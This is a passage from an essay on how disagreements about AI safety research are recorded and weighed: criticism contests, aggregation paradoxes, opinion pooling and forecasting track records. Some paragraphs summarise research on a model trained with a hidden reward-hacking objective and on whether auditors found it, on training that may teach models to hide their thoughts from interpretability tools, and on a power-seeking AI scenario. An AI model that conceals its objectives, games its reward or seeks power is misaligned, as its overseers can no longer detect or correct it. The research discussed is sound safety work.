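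Yudkowsky's next claim describes a weakness in the second reply. If developers train a model until their tools no longer detect bad thoughts, they may only have taught it to have thoughts the tools can't read. One team member thought this was important to be careful about, while another wasn't sure how much of a problem it would be in practice.

The best reply to Segerie's claim about auditing is an experiment Anthropic published in March 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. They asked four teams, who didn't know the objective, to investigate the model. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

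This shows that auditors can sometimes uncover a hidden objective, which is more than Segerie's claim suggests. It is much weaker evidence that they needed interpretability, because the successful teams used sparse autoencoders but also studied the model's behaviour and searched its training data. The researchers had also planted the objective themselves. If a model developed one by accident, its training data might contain no such clues.

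Segerie's claim that other methods usually do better held up well in Google DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with simpler techniques, and the team insists on such tests, which is close to what he wanted. But many of the simpler techniques also work on a model's internals, including the one that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested. The comparison therefore counts against one ambitious branch of the agenda but doesn't support the view that researchers should study only behaviour.

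Nanda now expects less from interpretability than many of the theories on his list require, so he and Segerie may disagree mainly about how many people should work on it.

The claim about harm is the hardest to test, and the interviewees who changed Euan McLean's mind about it relied mostly on their own judgement. Michael Nielsen (2025) makes a broader version of the objection in *ASI existential risk*. He accepts that artificial superintelligence could be an existential risk, but thinks the fundamental danger is the power it would give people, including the power to create other dangerous technologies. He also thinks much alignment work speeds up progress towards superintelligence. Evidence that alignment research contributes very little to AI capabilities might answer his objection, but a better lie detector for models wouldn't.

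### Paying people to disagree

Three contests in 2022 and 2023 offered money for criticism.

| Contest | What it asked for | Prize money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, 2022 | Criticism of effective altruism's ideas, organisations or priorities | $100,000 planned, $120,000 awarded | 341 entries, 31 prizes |
| Future Fund AI Worldview Prize, 2022 | Arguments that would change the fund's estimates of AI risk and of when AGI will arrive | $15,000 to $1.5 million per prize | Ended before the deadline |
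| Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest, 2023 | Essays on whether AGI will arrive by 2043, or on the risk of losing control of it | $225,000 | 135 entries, six prizes |

The first contest was about effective altruism as a whole. Its top prize winners included a critique of GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations and Jennifer Lin's review of "biological anchors", an influential method of forecasting AI that compares the computation used in training with the computation done by the brain. Lin's review was about when AI will arrive, so even this entry did not address which research would make AI safer.

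The Future Fund, a foundation financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran the contest with the most interesting design. The fund published its own estimates, such as a 15% chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI if AGI arrived by 2070, and offered its largest prizes to anyone who moved an estimate by a stated amount. This is close to paying people for cruxes. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned, and the contest ended.

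The contest's design also had problems unrelated to the fund's insolvency. The fund would have saved a lot of money by deciding that no entrant had persuaded it. It would also have paid nothing extra for a good argument that its estimates were already about right, so entrants had a reason to argue for extreme conclusions.

Open Philanthropy's contest replaced it, offering smaller prizes that didn't depend on changing anyone's mind by a fixed amount. One first prize went to Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, who argued that if investors expected AI to transform the economy or kill everyone soon, they would save less, and interest rates would be much higher than they were. The other went to Quintin Pope, who disputed that human evolution is evidence that an AI system's abilities will suddenly outpace its alignment. Another winning essay put the chance of deceptive alignment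 by default below 1%. Most of the winners gave reasons to worry less or to expect AGI later, so the judges were evidently willing to reward people who thought the sponsor was too pessimistic.

We can't tell whether the essays changed Open Philanthropy's views. It said that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning essays and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen different winners. It reported no new estimates. It could have asked the judges for their probabilities before and after reading the entries, which would have taken almost no effort.

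None of the three contests focused on a particular research agenda. The organisers of one that did could publish the agenda's theory of impact as a numbered list of assumptions and award a prize for the best argument against each. The researchers would then have to say which arguments they accepted. Entrants would also have a specific text to criticise, which many critics of AI safety lack.

### Who stays silent

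One person who disagreed with much of the usual case for AI risk asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for the best single article to argue against. Twelve people posted answers, recommending *AGI Ruin*, Joe Carlsmith's report, an overview by Dan Hendrycks and several other texts. One warned that the search would probably be unsatisfying because people worry about AI for such different reasons. The critic wanted to dispute, among other things, the claim that humanity gets only one critical try, but wasn't sure they would ever write the essay.

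This makes new organisations especially hard to criticise. Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the institute's arguments were too vague to rebut. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said one of his next tasks was to describe a set of open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps on Facebook. Until he did, an outside mathematician had little to evaluate. Even a detailed text may cover the wrong subject. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* restates the case in ten points because Yudkowsky's list is long and emphasises particular technical problems over the basics.

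An organisation can also have a reason to stay vague. A comment under Muehlhauser's reply suggested that donors give mostly out of goodwill, and that every additional claim gives them another chance to disagree. The theft from the institute is an example of this risk. According to other comments, many charities never report thefts because donors punish them for doing so. The institute's board expected the same but reported the theft anyway, and Karnofsky then counted it against the institute. He had good reason to, but other charities could easily draw the wrong conclusion that they should hide thefts.

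Critics inside the field have more to lose. Karnofsky could be blunt because he was deciding whether to recommend the institute and didn't depend on it for money, whereas grantees do depend on their funders. When Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a critique of existential risk research in 2021, they reported hearing privately from senior scholars who feared losing funding if they criticised leading figures in effective altruism. In 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had made departing employees choose between promising never to criticise the company and risking equity they had already earned, and OpenAI then dropped the practice. The month after the reports, 13 current and former employees of AI companies called for protection for people who raise concerns about risk. Nanda signed by name, but six of the others signed anonymously.

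These cases mostly involve criticism of companies and movements. We know less about whether researchers hide their doubts about particular agendas, but some probably do. Someone paid to work on interpretability has a reason not to say publicly that the work is useless, and a junior researcher may keep quiet about a paper they think is wrong because they hope to join the team that wrote it.

Other critics reject the terms of the debate. Someone who thinks "AGI" doesn't name anything definite can't usefully enter a contest that asks for the probability of AGI by 2043. Several prominent researchers in AI ethics think that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from harm that AI companies are already doing, so they have little reason to enter a contest that assumes future catastrophe is the right subject. Nielsen might have had trouble too, because he thinks the usual question about losing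 control of AI distracts from the main danger. When these critics don't enter, the recorded disagreement looks narrower than it is.

Prizes work best for outsiders who have an argument but no platform. The 2023 contest paid an average of under $1,700 per entry, and 129 of the 135 entries won nothing. That is poor pay for a specialist who would need several weeks to study an agenda, so a guaranteed fee would probably attract more specialists. Prizes also do little for grantees when their funder is the judge, because they would risk future grants for a small chance of winning and couldn't collect the money anonymously without an intermediary.

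Anonymity suits grantees and employees better, but readers lose information. The DeepMind team sorted each row of ratings from "agree" to "disagree" so that nobody could follow one person down the table. We can't tell whether the members who thought that limited AI systems might be enough to prevent a catastrophe also thought that countries or companies could cooperate to avoid building AGI. One comment suggests a connection, because its writer agreed that limited systems were insufficient "assuming #4", the claim that such cooperation is impossible. With a code number for each person, readers could have checked this for all eight, but colleagues in such a small team might have recognised each other.

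For a dispute about one agenda, it would be better if someone outside the field collected the criticism, checked each critic's expertise and conflicts of interest, and published each critic's comments under a lasting pseudonym. The researchers could then reply, and the critics could answer while staying anonymous. A year later, readers could ask the same critics whether the reply or a new experiment had changed their minds.

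## Combining many people's reasons into one record

All the interviews, survey answers, reviews and critiques about one research agenda might contain hundreds of opinions, and a funder would want a summary of them. Verdicts are easy to combine, for example by averaging reviewers' scores. Reasons are harder to combine because they depend on each other. A verdict follows from several premises, and people can agree on the verdict while disagreeing about the premises, or the other way round.

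### A majority for each premise and against the conclusion

Suppose three reviewers assess a proposal to scan frontier models for hidden goals. They agree that it deserves a grant if and only if the scan would work and developers would act on its results.

| | The scan would work | Developers would act | Fund it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Felix | Yes | No | No |
| Noor | No | Yes | No |
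| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The majority view is inconsistent even though each reviewer is consistent. Legal scholars first noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, explain that it arises because a different majority supports each premise, and the people who belong to both majorities (only Dana, in our example) are a minority.

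The conflict is even sharper in another of their examples, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each will agree only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises, so each premise has the support of two employees, but nobody supports the sacrifice.

A different voting rule won't solve the problem. List and Pettit considered every rule that turns individual yes-or-no answers into group answers, and set three conditions:

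- The rule works for any combination of answers, as long as each person is consistent.
- It gives everyone's answers the same weight.
- It treats every question alike, so the group's answer to a question depends only on people's answers to that question.

They proved that no such rule can guarantee that the group answers every question, never contradicts itself and accepts whatever follows from its other answers. The proof covers any set of questions that includes two separate claims and the claim that both are true, so it applies to almost any argument with more than one premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes a later result with slightly different conditions, under which the only possible rule is to always copy the same person's answers.

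A group therefore has to give something up. It could let a chair decide, vote only on the premises and accept whatever follows, or endorse a claim only if a very large majority supports it. If the majority for every endorsed claim is large enough, at least one person must hold all of those views, so they can't contradict each other. But for an argument with six premises and a conclusion, at least 11 of 12 reviewers would have to agree on each claim, and the group would often have no view. Simple majority voting also avoids contradictions if people can be lined up from left to right so that, on every question, everyone who says yes is on one side and everyone who says no is on the other.

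A record can avoid this contradiction more easily because it doesn't have to reach a verdict. If it keeps each reviewer's answers together in one row, a reader can see that only Dana accepts both premises. The contradiction appears only when someone totals each column and discards the rows. Many surveys publish only the totals, and the DeepMind team deliberately sorted its ratings so that nobody could reconstruct a row.

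### Voting on premises or on conclusions

The proposal loses if the funder counts votes on the conclusion but wins if it counts votes on the premises. In *Democracy and Argument*, Bovens and Rabinowicz asked which method is more likely to give the correct answer, assuming that people judge each premise independently and are right more often than not.

Voting on premises is always better at getting the right answer for the right reasons, which means judging both premises correctly. If right answers reached for the wrong reasons also count, voting on the conclusion can be better. This tends to happen when the group is small, its members are not very reliable, and few proposals should be accepted. The table applies Bovens and Rabinowicz's formulas to reviewers who judge each premise correctly 60% of the time, when each premise has a 50% chance of being true.

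| Number of reviewers | Chance of a correct decision, voting on premises | Chance of a correct decision, voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 73% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

Three reviewers do slightly better by voting on the conclusion than on the premises, but only because voting on the conclusion rejects more proposals, and three-quarters of proposals deserve rejection under these assumptions. They would reject a proposal that deserves funding 70% of the time by voting on the conclusion and 58% of the time by voting on the premises. A funder that worries most about missing a good agenda should therefore count votes on the premises even with a small panel. Most panels are small; Open Philanthropy, for example, published only five outside reviews of three MIRI papers.

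Premises are also more useful in a public record, because outsiders can only dispute published reasons. However, the reviewers first have to agree on what the premises are. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another person's conclusion. Felix might start from the belief that scans like this never change what developers do, and infer that something must be wrong with the scan. Some of Joe Carlsmith's reviewers were reluctant to accept his six premises as the right way to divide up the question, and a vote on each premise would have misrepresented their views.

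### When people agree for opposite reasons

Probabilities let people express doubt, but the same problem remains. Suppose two reviewers think the two premises are independent. One gives the first premise a 0.9 chance and the second a 0.1 chance, and the other reverses these numbers. Both conclude the proposal has a 0.09 chance of success. If we first average their probabilities for each premise, we get 0.5 for each, and the chance of success becomes 0.25.

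Neither answer is obviously right. The reviewers agree on 0.09, and neither believes 0.25. But Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part two*, call this kind of agreement "spurious", because the reviewers disagree about its basis. Dietrich and List propose first pooling people's probabilities for the basic claims, then using the results and an estimate of how those claims are correlated to calculate the probabilities of the other claims. They acknowledge that no purely formal test shows which claims are basic.

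If each reviewer is an expert on the premise they find likely, the funder might multiply the two high numbers and get 0.81. If each is an expert on the premise they doubt, the funder might multiply the two low numbers and get 0.01. A record that stored only the two verdicts would show perfect agreement and omit the reviewers' disagreement about both premises.

Carlsmith's and David Thorstad's estimates are a real example, though they concern AI risk in general. Their total risk estimates average about 2.6%. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives about 0.65%. Both methods are defensible, but the first gives an estimate four times as high.

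### Choosing an average

There are also several ways to average two probabilities. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, the sceptics began at roughly 0.1% and the concerned participants at roughly 25%. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is 12.55%, and the median is the same because there are only two. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, which gives about 0.001 for the first estimate and 0.333 for the second. The square root of the product of these odds is about 0.018, which corresponds to a probability of 1.8%.

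| Estimates | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 25% | 12.6% | 12.6% | 1.8% |
| 0.1%, 0.1% and 25% | 8.4% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 0.0000001% and 30% | 15% | 15% | 0.002% |

In the second row, one more sceptic cuts the median from 12.6% to 0.1%, which shows how much the median can depend on who took part. The third row uses the estimates of Claire and Riley from FRI's project. The arithmetic mean is almost exactly half of Riley's number, and still would be if Claire had said one in a million instead of one in a billion. The geometric mean gives much more weight to Claire's extreme confidence, which is sensible only if she has good grounds for it.

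The best way to pool people's estimates depends on why they disagree. If one of them is correct and we can't tell which, the arithmetic mean is appropriate. If each has some separate evidence, there is a better case for the geometric mean of odds. Another advantage of the geometric mean is that it gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling, as long as they agree how strongly to react to it.

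The geometric mean also has some empirical support. Satopää and colleagues found in 2014 that it beat the arithmetic mean and the median on 69 geopolitical questions, using forecasts from about 1,300 people. But the researchers could check the answers to those questions, and nobody will be able to check a forecast of extinction in time to improve the formula.

The geometric mean of odds can also produce probabilities that don't add up to 100%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example with three experts and three possible events, exactly one of which must happen. Each expert gives a different event a 50% chance and the other two 25% each. The geometric mean of odds gives every event 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. This would matter for a survey like that of Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, who asked which of several scenarios had caused a catastrophe. Dividing each result by the total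 would fix the sum, but would also change the probabilities.

Elkin and Pettigrew conclude in *Opinion Pooling* that no single method of combining opinions suits every purpose. One option they discuss is to keep a range, such as 0.1% to 25%, instead of a single number. A range is usually best for a record because a funder can check whether it would make the same decision at both ends. If so, the funder doesn't need an average.

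### How far apart the estimates are

The differences in the table are not unusual. In FRI's 2022 tournament, 88 superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The highest estimate was 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. A single estimate of zero makes the geometric mean of odds zero, regardless of the other estimates. Thorstad was answering a slightly different question, but his figure of 0.00002%, which some readers found absurdly low, would not have been among the lowest tenth of the superforecasters' estimates.

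The 29 AI experts' answers were closer together, ranging from about one in 1,000 to near certainty, apart from two outliers. But their answers on extinction by 2030 differed by a factor of around ten billion.

The gap between the groups also depends on the year being forecast. The experts' median was about 200 times the superforecasters' median for 2030, 36 times for 2050 and eight times for 2100. Quoting only the 2100 figure would hide the much larger gaps for the earlier years.

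Some of the spread probably comes from how people handle very small numbers. FRI asked members of the public how likely human extinction from any cause was by 2100. The median answer was 5% when FRI asked for a percentage, and one in 30 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. Experts may be less sensitive to wording, but a record should still include the exact question.

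FRI later compared the experts' accuracy on short-range questions with their long-range forecasts of risk and found no meaningful relationship. The long-range forecasts may not all be equally good, but this result gives no clear reason to put more weight on people with better short-range records, and there is no other obvious way to choose between the forecasts.

### Many holders, one source

Counting the people who hold a reason is also risky, because they may all have got it from the same source. Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 10% chance of success, and then hears that a specialist tested the method and found it promising. If such a report is three times as likely when the agenda will succeed as when it won't, the funder should raise its estimate to 25%. Five reports from separate tests would raise it to 96%. But if all five reports came from the same test, the estimate should stay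 at about 25%, because the last four would add little to the first.

Arguments differ somewhat from tests. If five people read one essay, think about it carefully and each find it convincing, their agreement is some evidence that the essay has no obvious mistake. Bovens and Rabinowicz note that a majority can be more reliable than one person even when the same opinion leaders influence everyone, as long as the influence isn't too strong. It is hard to know how strong the influence is, but in AI safety it may be considerable, because the field is small and its members read the same few authors.

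Several of the existing records overlap. Paul Christiano contributed to AI Impacts' interviews and Open Philanthropy's assessment of MIRI, and both Issa Rice's list and the DeepMind team's ratings refer to his opinions. Counting each appearance separately would overstate how many people share his views. Similarly, Field took his nine statements from the Gates transcripts, so finding the same objections in both projects isn't independent evidence that they are the most important.

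An interviewer can reduce this problem by asking people where they first came across an argument and whether they have any evidence of their own. A record can then state how many people hold each reason and how many separate sources it seems to have. The number of sources will often be a guess, since people forget where they got their ideas, but that's still better than counting every holder as a new source.

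### Merging entries without losing people

A useful record has to merge duplicates, or readers will find the same objection in 30 wordings. As in classifying objections, two entries belong together if the same evidence would answer both. The merged entry should keep each person's name or code number, their own words and the date, so that someone who disagrees with the merger can undo it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry gives an example of what is lost when the names are removed. Four medical experts give their opinions on some vaccines. Three think that vaccine A works for older people and one thinks it doesn't. If we combine their claims into one list and delete the repeats, "A works" and "A doesn't work" each appear once, and the list no longer shows the three-to-one majority. Duplicates therefore show how many people hold each view, even though they add no new reasons to the list.

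It's usually safer to split a compound objection into separate claims. Suppose a critic says that sparse autoencoders lose information and that methods needing less compute work just as well. If the record stores this as one claim and somebody refutes the second half, an editor may mark the whole objection as answered even though the first half is still open. The editor should still link the separate claims, in case the critic thinks that neither matters without the other.

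Minority objections need protection because most summaries start with the most common views. O'Brien and colleagues had a good statistical reason to drop 29 research areas with too few ratings, but a reader can't tell from a ranking whether the missing areas were bad or merely obscure. An objection held by only one person can be correct. A record can sort objections by how much each would matter if true, and state separately how many people hold it.

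Each reply belongs next to the objection it answers, with a note of which part of the objection it addresses and whether the critic accepts it. An editor who deletes an objection when a reply arrives assumes that the reply is right. Computer scientists similarly distinguish revising a set of beliefs, which usually means accepting the new information, from arbitrating between two equally reliable sources, which means keeping as much as possible from both. Editors should normally arbitrate. For example, Leo Gao's reply to the Google DeepMind team did not meet the team's own condition for changing its mind, so the objection should stay open.

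Dates matter for the same reason. Gates's interviewees spoke before ChatGPT came out, and some of their objections were predictions that people can now check. There is also some evidence that recent opinions deserve more weight. On about 850 resolved Metaculus questions, favouring recent forecasts improved the arithmetic mean more than switching to the geometric mean of odds did. This may not hold for philosophical arguments, which don't go out of date when a new model comes out, but it suggests that an undated forecast is much less useful than a dated one.

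When people change their minds, an editor should add a new entry and keep the old one. Carlsmith, for example, raised his estimate of the risk from about 5% to more than 10%. If the new number had replaced the old one, readers would find 12 reviews criticising an estimate that was no longer in the record. The new entry should also give the reason for the change, because otherwise readers can't tell whether an argument or an event changed his mind.

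### Catalogues compiled by language models

All this takes a lot of work, and language models can do some of it. A typical clustering tool turns each comment into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups the comments whose numbers are close together, and uses a language model to label each group. Such tools are good at finding comments on the same subject. But "interpretability will find deceptive models" and "interpretability won't find deceptive models" share a subject and most of their words, so a tool could easily put them in one group. It could also separate an economist and an engineer who have the same objection but describe it in different terms.

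There is little evidence on how often this happens. The people who checked the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues found that the models nearly always reported guests faithfully, but recognising that two guests have the same objection is a different skill.

Researchers could test the second skill fairly easily. They could pick 200 pairs of objections, ask two people separately whether the same evidence would answer both objections in each pair, and compare their answers with the tool's. They should report wrong mergers separately from missed ones, because a wrong merger hides somebody's objection, while a missed one only makes the list longer.

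A catalogue can get even basic publication details wrong. Longterm Wiki, a website with machine-assisted pages on cruxes in AI safety, has an entry for *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025), the *Risk Analysis* article by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues on FRI's adversarial collaboration. The entry dates the article to 2017 and credits it to David Ríos Insua, David Banks, Jesus Ríos and Jorge González-Ortega. Further down, the same page includes text the site stored from the publisher, with the correct names and a 2025 issue of the journal. The entry also places the article in a statistics reference work from the same publisher, so the software may have matched it with the wrong publication.

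The summary is hardly better. It states that the article "likely explores" how structured disagreement between AI safety researchers can improve risk assessment, which reads like a guess from the title. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, not safety researchers, and the article's subtitle is about the limits of adversarial collaboration. The entry still has a credibility rating of four out of five, inherited from the publisher. That rating reflects the journal's standards, not the accuracy of the entry.

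We can't judge how reliable the rest of the site is from one bad entry, but somebody could check a random sample. If 60 entries contained no errors, we could be about 95% confident that fewer than one in 20 entries on the site had one. The site's operators could also catch this kind of mistake automatically by comparing the author field with the names under the title in the stored text.

Errors like this are worth fixing early because people and other language models may copy them. If three more catalogues repeated the wrong authors, a reader who compared all four would find no discrepancy. Each machine-written entry should therefore link to the original passage and show whether a person has checked the entry against it.

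## What the records have changed

An accurate record of a disagreement might make no difference to anybody, but it could lead participants to change their beliefs, researchers to change their work, or funders to change their decisions, or it could help later readers find out who was right. There is much more evidence about participants and later readers than about researchers and funders, and nearly all of it concerns AI risk in general.

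### What participants believed afterwards

Five to six months after interviewing 97 AI researchers, Vael Gates emailed 86 of them to ask whether the conversation had affected them, and 82 replied. Of those, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said the interview had led them to do something new at work. Missing replies can't explain much of the effect on beliefs, because the share would still be about 43% if the 15 people who weren't emailed or didn't reply were all counted as unaffected.

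Self-report bias could explain more of the yes answers. Gates had interviewed and paid these people, and some may have answered yes to be polite. The questions also allowed only yes or no. A researcher who left the interview more confident that the alignment problem was overblown should have answered yes to the first question, and one who read a single paper could have answered yes to the second.

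None of the people who reported a new action had told Gates during the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment. People who said at the time that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect later (correlation 0.49). Either real changes of mind tend to last, or some people are more willing than others to tell an interviewer that the conversation was worthwhile.

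A more recent study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), surveyed the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026, before and after the event. Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, argued for about 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Attendees estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if nobody outside the AI companies did much to restrain them, choosing from seven ranges such as 40–60%.

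About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same range. The table leaves out one person who had never heard the arguments.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
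| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

All the groups began with similar estimates, so the familiar attendees had about as much room to move up as the others. They probably moved less because they had already heard the arguments and taken them into account. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may also have been better able to follow the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models understand human values because they learn from human writing. This is possible, but only two experts changed their answers. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, so attendees who had just learned a lot may have decided that they hadn't known much before.

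The two researchers were the speaker and the moderator, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk based on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The study had no comparison group, and it can't show whether the changes lasted because the second survey took place the same evening. Kestin and Soares point out that people who changed their estimates also tended to become more confident, and take this as a sign that their beliefs had really changed. They may be right, but a persuasive and misleading talk would have the same effect.

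The pattern weakens the hope that a record will settle a dispute about a research agenda, because nearly everyone in such a dispute is a specialist. In FRI's adversarial collaboration, both camps knew the subject well by the end, and their views also converged very little.

### Researchers who changed direction

Researchers do revise and abandon agendas, and some explain why. In the clearest cases, they cite a new result or the speed of AI progress rather than a critic's argument.

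One example is AI safety via debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges between them. The theory of impact is that people could supervise systems that know more than they do, because it should be easier to expose a false argument than to defend one. A group at OpenAI tried this with people in place of the AI systems. Dishonest debaters got away with changing what their words meant halfway through, so the group let debaters cross-examine each other. In December 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a harder problem, which they had found by giving someone a reason to defeat their own method. A dishonest debater could present an argument so long that neither side could find the mistake in it, even if the honest debater was sure there was one.

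The Google DeepMind interpretability team's move away from sparse autoencoders is similar. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published his critique of interpretability before the team did much of its work on the technique, so his arguments didn't deter it. The team reduced its investment because sparse autoencoders did poorly in comparisons with simpler methods. Segerie's insistence on such comparisons may have made them more likely, but the team cites its own results as the reason.

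MIRI changed direction twice. In December 2020, Soares wrote that a mostly unpublished research programme begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. In 2024, after concluding that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities and parted ways with its agent foundations team.

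Years earlier, Christiano and Open Philanthropy's other advisers had raised similar doubts about whether agent foundations could help in time. But MIRI attributed its decision to the pace of AI progress and the lack of progress on alignment. The critics may have been right without influencing MIRI, or they may have helped it recognise the problem sooner. We can't tell which from a public explanation written years later.

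When researchers do credit a critic, the change is usually smaller, such as MIRI's clarification of a proof after the 2016 reviews. FRI made a similar correction to a report on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The survey had asked panellists what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a given scenario, and FRI had reported the answers as the probability of that scenario. The two can differ a lot. Someone who is sure 23% of the panel will choose the rapid-progress scenario should answer 23%, even if they are sure those people will be wrong.

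The blogger titotal explained the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) changed the wording of its report, though it maintained that its main findings still stood. Comments under FRI's *Introducing LEAP* thank it for correcting that post as well. The critic clearly had an effect, because FRI changed the exact sentence at issue soon after people complained about it, but nobody had to give up a research programme.

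The cause of a larger change would be easier to identify if researchers said in advance what would make them stop. The DeepMind team has instead said what would make it return to ambitious reverse engineering. If that happens and the team does return, readers can compare its explanation with what it wrote in 2025.

### Funders and the missing comparison

The best evidence that a record changed a funding decision is still Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision to give MIRI a smaller grant than it had considered. That decision didn't require MIRI and its reviewers to agree. No sponsor of the prize contests reported that an entry had changed a grant.

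Other funders may well use such records without saying so. Funders rarely publish what they would have done without them, so outsiders can't tell whether the records changed a grant decision or went unread. A funder could solve this by writing down a provisional amount before reading the records and publishing it with the final amount.

### Who has been right so far

The forecasting projects are easier to check. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 172 questions in its 2022 tournament, and 38 now have known answers. According to FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the results that occurred.

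| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, so these rows alone don't show that the experts, who were also more worried about extinction, deserved more trust. The experts did worse on clean energy. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many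 of the questions were about unlikely events or slow trends.

Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to people's estimates of long-term risk, so knowing who was more surprised by AI progress doesn't yet help a reader decide whose estimate of extinction risk is better. A sceptic who badly misjudged how AI would do on a mathematics test could still be right that killing everyone is extremely hard.

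The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel has also been underestimating AI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Panellists forecast the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. Before the survey closed, METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new model.

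*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reaches the same conclusion from a wider set of forecasts. Benjamin Todd is on the panel and scored his own predictions along with everyone else's. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026. AI passed that level by the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. But he and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Todd isn't a neutral judge, because he had argued publicly that AGI could arrive by 2030, but anyone can check the figures.

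Forecasters don't always guess too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked at a different survey and found that the median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close. That group expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. The largest miss was on a cybersecurity test, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Whether forecasters underestimated AI therefore depends on which forecasters were asked and when.

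The panel has also changed its mind. FRI asked 264 experts and superforecasters twice, nine months apart, how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.36 to 0.17 points without any organised debate. The most obvious cause is that both groups watched the same nine months of AI progress. But not everyone moved the same way, as 15% of participants raised their answer by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by as much. The question was also only about AI's importance, and people can agree that AI will matter as much as electricity while disagreeing about whether it will kill people.

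### The 2030 cruxes in late 2026

A few of the cruxes from FRI's adversarial collaboration already have a likely answer. Each forecast in the table is a separate median.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of a yes | Concerned: risk after yes / no | Sceptics: chance of a yes | Sceptics: risk after yes / no | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves novel mathematics problems | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% | Apparently yes |
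| AI reaches a set standard of forecasting skill | 33% | 26% / 21% | 19% | 0.20% / 0.10% | Yes or close |
| A developer tries to disable or destroy an AI system that cost at least $10 million because it sought power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% | Open |
| Yearly corporate investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | 12% | 10% / 25.8% | 5% | 0.05% / 0.11% | Very unlikely |

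The answer to the mathematics question surprised both camps. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026 and hundreds of other open problems by October, although mathematicians have yet to validate the Millennium Prize proof. Neither camp had expected this to matter much for the risk, and the median concerned participant would have become slightly less worried. By both camps' earlier judgement, then, the results are not proof that the sceptics were wrong about extinction.

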